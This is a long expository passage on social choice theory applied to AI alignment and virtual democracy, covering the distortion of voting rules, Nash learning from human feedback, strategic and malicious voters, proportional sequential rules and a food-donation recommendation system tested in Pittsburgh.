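With m options, plurality's distortion is at most m². The winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the voters. Each of those voters assigns it a utility of at least 1/m, because a favourite cannot be worth less than the average option. Its welfare is therefore at least 1/m², and no option's welfare can exceed 1.

No deterministic rule can do much better than plurality. Suppose there are m options and the voters form m − 2 equal groups, each with its own favourite. Half of the groups rank p second and the other half rank q second. If the rule picks one group's favourite, that group may be indifferent between all the options, while one of the two halves values its second choice as much as its first. If the rule picks p or q, that option may be worth nothing to anyone. With ten options, every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 21 on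 this profile, and plurality has a distortion of at most 100 on any profile.

The Borda count and Copeland's rule have no such limit, as a profile with four options shows:

| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | a | w | b | c |
| One third | b | w | c | a |
| One third | c | w | a | b |

Option w beats each of the others by two to one and has the most Borda points, so both rules elect it. But if each voter cares only about their favourite, w provides no welfare, while a, b and c provide ⅓ each. If the voters instead like their second choice as much as their first, w provides ½ and the others provide ⅙ each. Both rules choose well in the second case, but distortion measures only the worst case.

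Plurality has a guarantee only because a first place, unlike a second place, proves that an option is worth something to a voter. The guarantee is very weak. With the food charity's 238 organisations, it allows the winner to have as little as 1/56,644 of the best option's welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider it a major drawback that the framework favours plurality, a rule that social choice theorists widely disregard.

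Random choice helps because it gives every strongly held preference some chance of prevailing. In the opening example, a coin toss has an expected welfare of 0.5, which reduces the loss from a factor of 2.9 to 1.5. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives a randomised rule whose distortion grows only with √m, the best possible rate. The same rate holds if each voter's utilities range from 0 to 1 instead of summing to 1.

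Stronger assumptions about the utilities also improve the guarantees. One line of work places voters and options in a space and measures a voter's dissatisfaction with an option by the distance between them. Anshelevich and colleagues report that Copeland's rule then chooses an option whose total distance from the voters is at most five times that of the best option, and that the best deterministic rule achieves a factor of three. But real preferences may not fit this model. Gölz and colleagues point out that, under the distance assumption, if one person likes both x and y and another likes x, the second person must like y too.

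*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) assumes that utility is linear in an option's features, which is closer to virtual democracy. Its deterministic rule finds the option with the highest value on each feature and holds a plurality vote among those options. With d features, the rule's distortion is at most d³ however many options there are, so duplicates do not weaken the guarantee. For the charity's seven features, that bound would be 343. However, the proof requires non-negative features and weights that sum to one, which a feature like distance does not naturally satisfy.

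### Whether learned utilities solve the problem

A virtual democracy does not have to reduce its models to rankings. It could instead add up the average values that the models give each option and choose the highest total. The case against doing so has three premises:

1. A person's answers determine their utilities only relative to the noise. Multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same number leaves every answer equally likely, and so does adding a constant to all the utilities.
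2. Adding two people's utilities therefore requires an assumption about how their scales compare, and neither person's choices can test it.
3. The usual assumptions can lead to different decisions, and choosing between them means deciding how much influence each person should have.

The table illustrates the third premise with three voters, whose lowest values are set to zero.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
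| Voter A's fitted values | 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Voter B's fitted values | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Voter C's fitted values | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal noise | **3** | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | **1.6** | 1.5 |
| Total with equal sums | 0.63 | 1.04 | **1.33** |

Equal noise means adding the fitted values unchanged, which gives the most influence to people who answer consistently. Equal ranges means dividing each voter's values by that voter's highest, so that everyone's gap between best and worst counts the same. A volunteer who hardly minds where the food goes then has as much influence as a pantry manager whose clients depend on it. Equal sums means scaling each voter's values to the same total, which favours people like voter C, who wants only one option, over people like voter B, who must divide that total between two.

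Ge and colleagues interpret normalisation as giving all voters equal influence, much like the principle of one person, one vote. This aim is morally defensible, but it differs from maximising welfare. If one person has more at stake than others, equalising the scales discards the information the designer wanted.

Scaling voters' scores to equal ranges or equal sums also makes the result depend on the list of options. Adding a terrible option can stretch a voter's range, which shrinks the scaled differences between the other options, so a losing option can change the winner. A designer can avoid this by setting each voter's scale once, over a fixed set of typical cases.

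### Noise as evidence of strength

One reply is that people's inconsistency already reveals how strongly they feel. If the 51% in the opening example are nearly indifferent, they should not all choose x. In a model with logistic noise, a voter chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u − v)), where u and v are the voter's utilities for x and y, between 0 and 1. A higher β means less noise. When β = 4, people choose the best possible option over the worst 98% of the time. The 51% then split almost evenly, and nearly all of the 49% choose y. Option x gets about 26% of the votes and y gets 74%, close to their shares of the welfare.

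This limits how much welfare a majority vote can lose. The curve σ is steepest at zero and flattens out, so votes understate strong preferences relative to weak ones, but only to a certain degree. Gölz and colleagues express this as an inequality:

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(L·u − ℓ·v),

where L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Here βL is the slope of the curve at zero, and βℓ is its average slope as the difference in utility goes from 0 to 1. Averaging over the voters turns the left side into x's share of the vote minus ½, and turns u and v into the welfare of x and y. If x wins, the left side is at least zero, so y's welfare is at most L/ℓ times x's. For β = 4, that is a factor of 2.07.

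*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) extends the analysis to more than two options, assuming a very large electorate whose rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model. A Copeland winner may lose to the best option, provided that the winner beats a third option that beats the best one. Applying the two-option limit to each of these two wins would allow a loss of (L/ℓ)², or 25 when β = 10. Alipour and Goyal prove that for both Copeland's rule and the Borda count, the loss is at most 2L/ℓ, or 10, regardless of the number of options.

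| Rule | Distortion with exact rankings and utilities that sum to one, 238 options | Distortion with noisy rankings, β = 4, 238 options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | at most 56,644 | at least 26 |
| Borda count | unlimited | at most 4.1 |
| Copeland's rule | unlimited | at most 4.1 |

Plurality does badly because similar options split its votes, which can let a small minority's favourite win. Rules designed for the older theory also do badly. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) presents a rule with nearly optimal guarantees both for distances and for utilities that sum to one. But Alipour and Goyal show that the rule's distortion under noise can grow with the logarithm of the number of options.

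These results do not refute the argument from the three premises, because they rely on the equal-noise assumption that β is the same for everyone. If the 51% care very little but answer so carefully that they nearly always choose x, x wins and the loss is again a factor of 2.9.

The guarantees also require the system to count the models' probabilities. If it instead uses each model's most probable ranking as the ballot, the whole 51% counts for x again.

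### The guarantee for Nash learning

Developers who train language models on human feedback face the same problem with less information, often only one or a few comparisons from each person. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below L/ℓ. In their example, a small minority gives one option a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while the majority gives that option 0 and the others a tiny positive utility. With the right group sizes, the two options in every pair are chosen equally often, so the data can't be used to tell which option is special, even though its welfare is L/ℓ times that of any other.

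*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit. It treats choosing a response as a game in which two players each pick a lottery over responses, and the player whose response people prefer wins. The method looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats on average, which is a maximal lottery when the model may choose any response. Such a lottery gets at least half of the votes against the best option. Averaging the earlier inequality over the random draws then shows that the best option's welfare is at most L/ℓ times the lottery's expected welfare.

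Developers also keep the trained model close to the original one. The Nash guarantee still holds relative to the best lottery that stays that close, but the distortion of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all the training comparisons involve a response c that the original model hardly ever produces. The scores of a and b then depend mostly on how they fare against c, and a tiny minority that loves b can raise b's score above a's, even though a produces far more welfare. The trained model can seldom produce c, so it produces b instead of a.

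The case requires a large mismatch between the training comparisons and the model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how the standard method performs without one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this mismatch and a version of the method that clips extreme rewards. In their subtitle, they call the method "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

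High average welfare can still leave some groups badly off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained several methods on the comparisons, and measured welfare on the ratings of people held out from training. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, the distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random. A method that gave different lotteries to different groups reduced it to 1.08. These losses were small even though the theory gave no guarantee for simulated choices without noise. Real preferences may lead to much smaller losses than the worst case, although the test assumed that a rating of 4 meant the same welfare for everyone.

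### What carries over to a single decision

A donation goes to one organisation, so the system can't give each group its own choice. It could use a maximal lottery, which picks an option with certainty if that option beats every other by majority. When the majorities form a cycle, the lottery divides its probability between several options, and its guarantee holds on average over many draws. That guarantee is more useful to a charity that makes dozens of similar decisions a day than to a car that may face a single dilemma.

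If a system must not randomise, using the Borda count or Copeland's rule roughly doubles the possible loss. A deterministic rule that uses pairwise majorities rounded to a fixed precision cannot get much below ⅝β when β is large, compared with ½β for the lottery. The system could also pick any option that has a positive probability in the maximal lottery. If dissatisfaction is a distance, *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that the total distance for any such option is at most 4 + √17 (about 8.1) times the total for the best one.

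The charity also has information that developers of language models often lack. It knows which voter gave each answer, and it can predict every pairwise comparison on the list, so no option dominates the data as c did. Gölz and colleagues note that enough repeated answers from one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant. If everyone's noise is equal, adding up well-fitted values finds the best option without a lottery. If the noise differs between people, neither method keeps its guarantee.

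### Other measures of welfare

Even if utilities are comparable, the designer must decide whether to maximise their total. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst-off voter has the highest utility. The Nash product multiplies the utilities instead of adding them, which favours options that give everyone something. It is unrelated to Nash learning, though both are named after John Nash. The table compares the three rules using learned utilities measured from a common baseline, the value of throwing the food away.

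| Option | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 5 | 1 | **15** | 1 | 45 |
| y | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 3 | **72** |
| z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | **4** | 64 |

The three measures also depend on different assumptions about the scales. If the designer divides voter A's values by three, the option with the largest sum changes from x to z, and the maximin choice changes from z to y. Option y still has the largest product, because rescaling one voter multiplies every option's product by the same number. Using the product therefore avoids comparing the sizes of different people's utilities, but it requires a meaningful zero. Adding 2 to all of voter C's values gives x the largest product, but it doesn't change which option has the largest sum, because every total rises by 2. Pairwise comparisons between organisations cannot reveal this zero, so the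 charity would also have to ask its voters to judge throwing the food away.

The maximin rule needs both the scale and the zero of each person's utilities, and it is the most sensitive to errors in the models. With a million voters, the lowest predicted utility probably belongs to someone whose model is badly wrong. The product of utilities is less sensitive, but one prediction close to zero can still eliminate an option that everyone else likes.

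Rankings alone can give a stronger guarantee for the product of people's utilities than for their sum. Ebadian and colleagues give a randomised rule whose distortion for the Nash product grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. But single anonymous comparisons are not enough to maximise such measures directly. Suppose one option gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The two options have the same sum and the first has the higher product, but each wins half of the comparisons, just as if everyone were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, so a designer can then maximise any of these measures.

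## How often a minority prevails, and what strategic answers do

Welfare measures apply to one decision at a time, so a system can make a defensible choice in every case and still decide against the same people each time. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated how often a minority gets its way when a system averages everyone's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed. A minority that answers honestly wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and strategic answers can reduce the share it wins to zero.

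### The minority's share under averaging

The model has two groups, a majority and a minority, and everyone in a group has the same weights. The minority makes up a share α < 1/2 of the population. Feffer and colleagues scale each person's weights to length one, so neither group gains influence by answering more consistently. If a is the majority's weight vector and d is the minority's, the average points in the direction of (1 − α)a + αd. Each case offers two options, and the distribution of their features favours no direction.

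The minority's share of the disputed cases is then a ratio of two angles:

1. A voter with weights β prefers option x to option z if β·(x − z) is positive, which means that x − z points within 90 degrees of β.
2. Suppose the groups' vectors are φ degrees apart. In the plane that contains both vectors, the groups disagree when x − z falls in either of two wedges, each φ degrees wide. Since all directions are equally likely, they disagree in 2φ/360 = φ/180 of cases.
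3. By the same reasoning, if the average is ψ degrees from the majority's vector, it contradicts the majority in ψ/180 of cases.
4. The average lies between the two groups, so it contradicts the majority only when the minority does too. The minority therefore wins ψ/φ of the disputes.

To find ψ, we can split d into a part along a, of length cos φ, and a part at right angles to it, of length sin φ. This gives

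tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

For a minority of 30% and groups 90 degrees apart, tan ψ is 0.3/0.7, so ψ is about 23 degrees and the minority wins 23/90, or 26%, of the disputes. If the groups are 150 degrees apart, ψ is about 19 degrees and the minority wins only 13%.

| Angle between the groups | Minority of 10% | Minority of 30% | Minority of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 10% | 30% | 45% |
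| 90 degrees | 7% | 26% | 44% |
| 150 degrees | 2% | 13% | 36% |

The minority does worst when the groups disagree most. When the two groups' vectors are 150 degrees apart, the minority's vector points mostly opposite to the majority's, so it shortens the average more than it turns it. Shortening the average changes no decisions, because only its direction affects them. Disputes also become more common as the angle grows, rising from 17% of cases at 30 degrees to 83% at 150.

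Averaging still favours this minority more than majority rule does. If the system held a separate vote on each two-option case, a united 70% would win every dispute. Longer lists of options leave more room for compromise. If 70% of voters rank four options w, x, y, z and 30% rank them x, y, z, w, the Borda count elects x, the minority's favourite, with an average of 2.3 points to w's 2.1.

The exact percentages depend on the assumption that options vary equally in all directions. Real options don't, and if most disputes fell in one part of the wedge, the minority could win nearly all of them or almost none. The analysis also assumes that each group is uniform, which real groups are not. Feffer and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and argue that the problem would remain without it.

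### Taking turns over many decisions

When each donation goes to a single recipient, a system can give a minority a 30% say by letting it decide 30 donations in every 100. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules that do this. In each round, every voter approves one or more of the options, and the rule picks one. A voter's utility is the number of rounds in which they approved the chosen option.

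The researchers' conditions for proportionality do not require anyone to define the groups in advance. They apply to every set of voters who share an approved option in some of the rounds. If a group makes up a share α of the voters and agrees in k rounds, it deserves α·k decisions, rounded down. The conditions differ in what it means for a group to receive a decision:

- **Proportional Justified Representation (PJR):** in at least that many rounds, some member of the group approves the decision.
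- **Extended Justified Representation (EJR):** at least one member approves at least that many decisions.

Both have weak versions that protect only groups that agree in every round.

One of the paper's examples has four voters and eight rounds. Two voters approve option a in every round, but one also approves b and the other also approves c. As half the voters, they together deserve four of the eight decisions. A rule that picks b twice and c twice satisfies PJR, although each of the two voters approves only two decisions. EJR rules this out because it requires at least one of them to approve four or more.

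Sequential Phragmén is a rule that handles decisions as they arrive. It adapts a method that the mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which voters who approve the decision share:

1. Every voter starts with a load of zero.
2. For each option, the rule works out how to spread one more unit over the option's supporters so that the highest load among those who take a share is as low as possible. Supporters who already have a high load may take none.
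3. The rule picks the option for which this highest load is lowest, and updates its supporters' loads.

Suppose seven voters always want one option, x, and three always want another, y. The organisations that x and y stand for can change from one donation to the next.

| Decision | Load per supporter if x wins | Load per supporter if y wins | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | x |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | x |
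| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | y |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.67 | x |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | x |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | y |

After ten decisions, the majority has won seven and the minority three. The angle between the groups makes no difference.

Chandak and colleagues prove that Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR but not even weak EJR. Two other rules give stronger guarantees but need more information. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter the same budget to spend on decisions. It satisfies weak EJR, but requires the number of decisions in advance. Proportional Approval Voting counts a voter's first approved decision as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and maximises the total across voters. It satisfies full EJR, but requires every voter's preferences in every round before the first decision. A food charity cannot foresee its donations, so Sequential Phragmén suits it best.

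The researchers tested these rules on a virtual democracy built from the Moral Machine data. Individual users had answered too few questions for accurate models, so the researchers fitted a Plackett-Luce model for each of 197 countries and treated each country as one voter. They generated 100 cases with 100 options each, and every country approved the option its model ranked highest. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from each country.

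The single model chose the same option as a simple count of approvals in 84% of cases. The proportional rules distributed satisfaction much more evenly, and a country at the 25th percentile approved more of the decisions these rules produced. Training on equal amounts of data from each country therefore did not give the countries proportional influence.

The experiment shows how the rules treat models that disagree, but not how much real populations would gain. The countries' models mostly agreed on random options, so the researchers generated options that caused disagreement, and they measured satisfaction by the models' own predictions. They found a similar result in real ballots from American local and state elections, where Proportional Approval Voting made satisfaction more equal and barely lowered the average.

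All these rules count each decision equally, whatever its size, so a minority could receive its share of the donations by number but get only the small ones. Chandak and colleagues suggest adding weights for importance to the model.

### Why honest answers may not be the best strategy

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With more options, voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. In the 21-voter example, plurality elects A, which the six supporters of C rank last. If one of them votes for B instead, A and B tie. If a second does the same, B wins, which both prefer to A winning.

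The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that this is a general problem. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, the rule is either a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite, or open to manipulation. Replacing averages with Borda counts therefore does not solve the problem.

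Proportional rules have a similar weakness. Chandak and colleagues note that an earlier theorem by Peters rules out a strategyproof proportional rule in their setting. Under Sequential Phragmén, a voter can gain by hiding their support for an option that will win anyway. Suppose three voters all want the same option in the first round and three different options in the second. If all are honest, each has a load of ⅓ after the first round, and the second round is a three-way tie. If one voter pretends to want something else in the first round, the shared option still wins, but the other two voters take on a load of ½ each. The dishonest voter's load is still zero, so their favourite wins the second round.

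### A game between the two groups

Feffer and colleagues also analyse the average when both groups answer strategically. Each group reports a vector of length one, which may differ from its true vector, and wants the average to point as closely as possible in the direction of its true vector.

A strategic minority can gain a little against an honest majority. It turns the average furthest by reporting a vector at right angles to the resulting average. The turn is then sin⁻¹(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the people, or about 25 degrees for a minority of 30%. This raises the share of disputes that the minority wins from 26% to 28% if the groups are 90 degrees apart, and from 13% to 17% if they are 150 degrees apart. The best report is about 115 degrees from the majority's vector in both cases, so the minority exaggerates its disagreement in the first case and understates it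 in the second.

A strategic majority can point the average in any direction it likes, because it has more than half of the total weight and can cancel any sideways pull from the minority. If a minority of 30% pulls at right angles to the majority's true vector, the majority can tilt its report 25.4° the other way. Its sideways pull is then 0.7 × sin 25.4° ≈ 0.3, equal to the minority's, so the average points along the majority's true vector.

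These two reports form a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither group can gain by changing its report and neither chooses its report at random. In any such equilibrium the majority wins every dispute, because if it lost one, it could get a better result by changing its report to shift the average. So when both groups report strategically, averaging gives the minority no more than a majority vote would.

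A pure equilibrium exists only if the groups are less than 180° − sin⁻¹(α/(1 − α)) apart, where α is the minority's share. This limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 125° for one of 45%. Beyond it, the minority gains by pulling the average around the circle the other way. The majority then tilts in the opposite direction, the minority switches back, and the reports never settle.

The theorem shows what well-informed groups could do, but there is less reason to think real respondents would do it. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that a group's members need not collude, because they all want the same result. But each member must know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average, and someone answering questions about car crashes on a website knows neither. A small stakeholder group that meets regularly, like the food charity's, could find out more easily.

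If people can report vectors of any length, one person can move the average anywhere, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. With fitted models, a person can gain some extra influence without lying about their priorities, because more consistent answers produce larger weights. The system can prevent this by scaling everyone's weights to the same length.

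### Medians

A median limits the influence of extreme reports. Suppose people vote on a single number and each wants the result to be close to their own. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is then strategyproof. A voter whose number is above the median doesn't change the result by reporting an even higher one. Reporting a number below the median can only lower it, which moves the result further from the number they want.

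One of two common ways to extend the median to preference models with several weights is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately. It is strategyproof for individuals if each voter wants every weight to be close to their own, although a group may still gain by coordinating. But in a virtual democracy, decisions depend on the ratios between weights. Suppose a volunteer gives nearness and waiting time a weight of 1 each, a second voter reports 3 for nearness and 0 for waiting time, and a third reports 3 and 4. The medians are 3 for nearness and 1 for waiting time. If the volunteer instead reports 3 for waiting time, both medians become 3, and because the weights are now equal, the system decides exactly as the volunteer wants.

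The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug-of-war in which each voter pulls with the same force at any distance. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) shows that moving one report directly away from the geometric median leaves the median unchanged, so a voter gains nothing by exaggerating in that direction. A colluding minority cannot move the geometric median wherever it likes.

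But it is not strategyproof, since a voter can gain by reporting a target other than their true one. In an example with three voters, one of them brings the result closer to their true target by a factor of nearly 1.15, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no limit on this factor holds for all sets of reports. When many voters' reports come independently from a smooth distribution, the possible gain has a limit that depends on the distribution. The researchers also warn of a vicious cycle. A strategic voter does best by reporting a vector closer to the issue that most divides the others, and if everyone does this, the vote may come to ignore every other issue.

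Neither median helps the minority in the two-group model. More than half of the reports are identical, so both medians equal the majority's vector, and the majority wins every dispute even if everyone reports honestly. Feffer and colleagues therefore suggest that the coordinate-wise median, though stable, might be worse than averaging.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship picks one voter at random and follows that voter's preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule it out, because the theorem covers only rules that don't use chance. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a voter's report matters only if that voter is picked, and an honest report then gives the voter the best outcome. It is also proportional on average, because a 30% minority has a 30% chance of winning each dispute.

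When a system decides by drawing a voter at random, how proportional the results are depends on how often it draws. If a carmaker drew one person's model for a whole fleet, the minority would win either every dispute or none. If the food charity drew a new voter for each donation, a 30% minority would have about a 95% chance of winning between 21 and 39 of 100 disputes. Sequential Phragmén would give that minority 30 wins, but voters could manipulate the method.

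Gibbard found such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance. They also ignore everyone except the chosen voter, so they can never select a compromise that nobody ranks first, even if everybody would like it almost as much as their first choice. A poor draw matters more in a life-or-death choice than in one of many donations, where it affects only one delivery.

The system must also know what each voter would choose. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooled comparisons do not reveal this. If half of the voters rank a, b, c and the other half rank c, b, a, every pairwise contest is a tie. Every contest is also a tie if half rank b, a, c and the other half rank c, a, b. But b is nobody's first choice in the first population and half the voters' first choice in the second. A system that keeps a separate model for each voter avoids the problem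 because it can pick one of the models.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues propose two conditions for systems that have only pooled data. An option's probability of winning should be at least some positive multiple of the share of people who rank it first, and no group smaller than the whole population should be able to guarantee that its favourite wins. Both the Borda count and maximal lotteries violate these conditions, because with two options a bare majority's favourite is certain to win. The researchers' method estimates which first-choice shares are compatible with the pooled comparisons and bases the probabilities on those shares.

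### Answering before the cases are known

Some kinds of manipulation are harder in a virtual democracy than in an ordinary election, where voters know the options and may have seen polls, because people answer before anyone knows the cases. In the 21-voter example, C's supporters had to know that the contest was between A and B. A food charity's volunteer cannot know which organisations will be close rivals for a donation next month. A linear model also spreads the effects of a lie, because a voter who wants to lower one organisation's ranking must also lower the ranking of every organisation with similar features.

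But it makes exaggerating a general priority easier. A volunteer who believes that the others neglect distance can overstate its importance in one set of answers, which will then influence every later decision. A recipient organisation could likewise favour features that describe it.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study this situation, in which people answer a fixed set of comparisons before the system makes any decisions. In one of their examples, one person cares only about a first feature and another only about a second. Option a scores 0.5 on both features, and option b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both people are honest, a has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. The first person can make b win by pretending to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. With reported weights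 of 0.71 and −0.71, the totals are 0.5 for a and 0.53 for b, and the first person's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Researchers have proved that one strategic person can make a recent method that maximises total welfare produce an almost arbitrarily bad outcome. In their example, the person claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including that person, cares about, and this false preference determines the system's choice.

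Preventing such lies completely can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that with k people, any strategyproof method can produce as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. If utilities are non-negative, random dictatorship achieves at least this share on average, because each person has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite. The typical loss may be far smaller than in this worst case.

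The proposed compromise takes the median of each weight and allows for estimation error by judging each possible policy by its worst plausible value. The potential gain from lying then shrinks as people answer more questions. The proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature of its decisions independently. Under that assumption, only the sign of each median weight matters, so nobody can gain by correcting a ratio as the volunteer did. The food charity doesn't meet this condition, because it has to choose among existing organisations and may find none that is both close by and in great need.

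The method also needs a lot of data. Its upper bound on lost welfare includes a term proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of voters, n is the number of questions each voter answers, and d is the number of features each option has. With 30 voters, seven features and 100 answers each, k√(d/n) is about 8. Each voter would have to answer 6,300 questions to reduce it to 1.

### Malicious participants

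A strategic voter wants a better result for themselves, but a malicious one may only want to do damage. Anyone can take part in an open website like the Moral Machine, including malicious voters. Taking the median score protects against a malicious minority, but if each person rates only a few of thousands of options, attackers may make up most or all of the people who rated a particular option.

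Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore limit the influence of each voter directly. They require that adding or removing one voter changes each option's score by at most a fixed amount L. If there are F malicious voters, they can then change a score by at most F·L, whatever they report. Neither the mean nor the ordinary median has this property. The researchers' modified median chooses the score s that minimises

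s²/(2L) + the sum of |s − each reported score|.

The first term pulls the combined score towards zero, more strongly the further the score is from zero. Each report pulls the score towards its own value with a force of 1, however extreme that value is. With L = 0.1, a lone attacker who gives an option 100 raises its combined score only from 0 to 0.1. Ten honest voters who all give it 1 are just enough to raise its combined score to 1.

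The protection makes the system slower to reflect real agreement, because a smaller L means more honest people have to rate each option. Voters also use scales differently, so the full algorithm, called Mehestan, first compares how pairs of voters rated the same options and puts their scores on a common scale. It also limits each voter's influence on this step.

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 honest voters and 300 options, and measured how closely the results matched the true scores. Without attackers, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly. When the honest voters rated about 8% of the options and the attackers rated all of them, Mehestan was more accurate with L = 0.1 than without a limit. The attackers all submitted the same random scores, so the test does not show how well the method would withstand a carefully planned attack. The researchers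 leave open whether voters could gain by answering strategically.

A limit per voter also does little against someone who registers thousands of accounts, since F·L grows with each account. The system would still have to verify its voters' identities. The food charity knows its voters personally, and its Borda count already limits how many points each of them can give an option.

If the system learns each person's preferences partly from other people's answers, it would need to limit attackers' influence during training as well as at the voting stage. In a hierarchical model, false answers shift the group's average, which changes the predictions for honest people who have answered few questions. The attackers then influence those people's votes as well as their own.

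## Systems that have been built and tested

Few of the methods described so far have run outside a simulation. The closest attempts are a recommendation tool for 412 Food Rescue, a tie-breaking method for kidney exchanges, a program called the Habermas Machine that helps small groups agree on a statement, and the online consultation platforms Polis and Remesh.

| System | Voters | How it combines preferences | Who decides |
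|---|---|---|---|
| Food charity | 23 employees, donors, volunteers and recipients | Weighted Borda count of predicted rankings | A dispatcher |
| Kidney exchange | 289 online workers | One model fitted to everyone's answers | A matching program, in simulation |
| Habermas Machine | Usually five people per group | Ranked vote on predicted rankings | The same people, in a real vote |
| Polis and Remesh | Everyone who joins a consultation | Predictions fill in missing votes | Officials or organisers |

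### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Lee and colleagues worked with the food charity for a year. Their voters included all the staff who oversaw donation matching, and they recruited the rest from people who answered an email. The 23 voters were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who answered together as one voter. Eight of the 23 dropped out after the first few sessions.

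Each voter first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations, and 13 voters later compared another 50 to 100 pairs. The features of each organisation included travel time, the number of clients, the poverty rate of the area and the number of weeks since the last donation. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear Thurstone-Mosteller model to each voter's answers. Fifteen voters also wrote explicit rules that gave points to each feature. The researchers then showed these voters both models without saying which was which, and asked which one represented them better. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rules.

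Each of 14 voters made 50 new comparisons. On average, the learned models were right 83% of the time and the written rules 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. Their average is lower than the accuracy of about 90% that Kahng and colleagues report for the same project.

Two participants chose between their models for reasons other than accuracy. One man chose the rules he had written, although they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices. An employee found that comparing pairs made her think of daily problems such as travel time, while her written rules favoured poorer areas. She chose the learned model because she considered it more practical. The way a designer asks the questions can therefore change which preferences the system counts.

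All but one of the participants wanted the groups to have different amounts of influence. The researchers averaged the weights that participants suggested, which gave employees 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group's votes were divided evenly among its members, so an employee had about 15 votes in 100 and a donor fewer than two. These weights make the system more sensitive to errors in the employees' models. Independent errors in the models cancel only about as well as they would among 12 voters with equal weights.

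For each donation, the system ranks the organisations in about five seconds and shows the dispatcher the top twelve. The screen shows each organisation's Borda score, its average rank in each group of voters, and any feature on which it is in the top 10%. The dispatcher makes the choice, and almost all the participants approved of this, mostly because a person may know things that the system doesn't. One employee gave the example of an organisation that especially wants peaches because it bakes peach pies.

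Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations that the charity had received over five months in 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
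| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The lower Gini index is weak evidence for the voting method, because choosing recipients at random reduced it further, to 32. The system also sent food to somewhat poorer areas without making the trips longer, which is more impressive. But these results come from a simulation. It excluded organisations that were closed or did not accept the type of food, but in practice an organisation may also decline a donation, and a dispatcher may ignore the recommendation.

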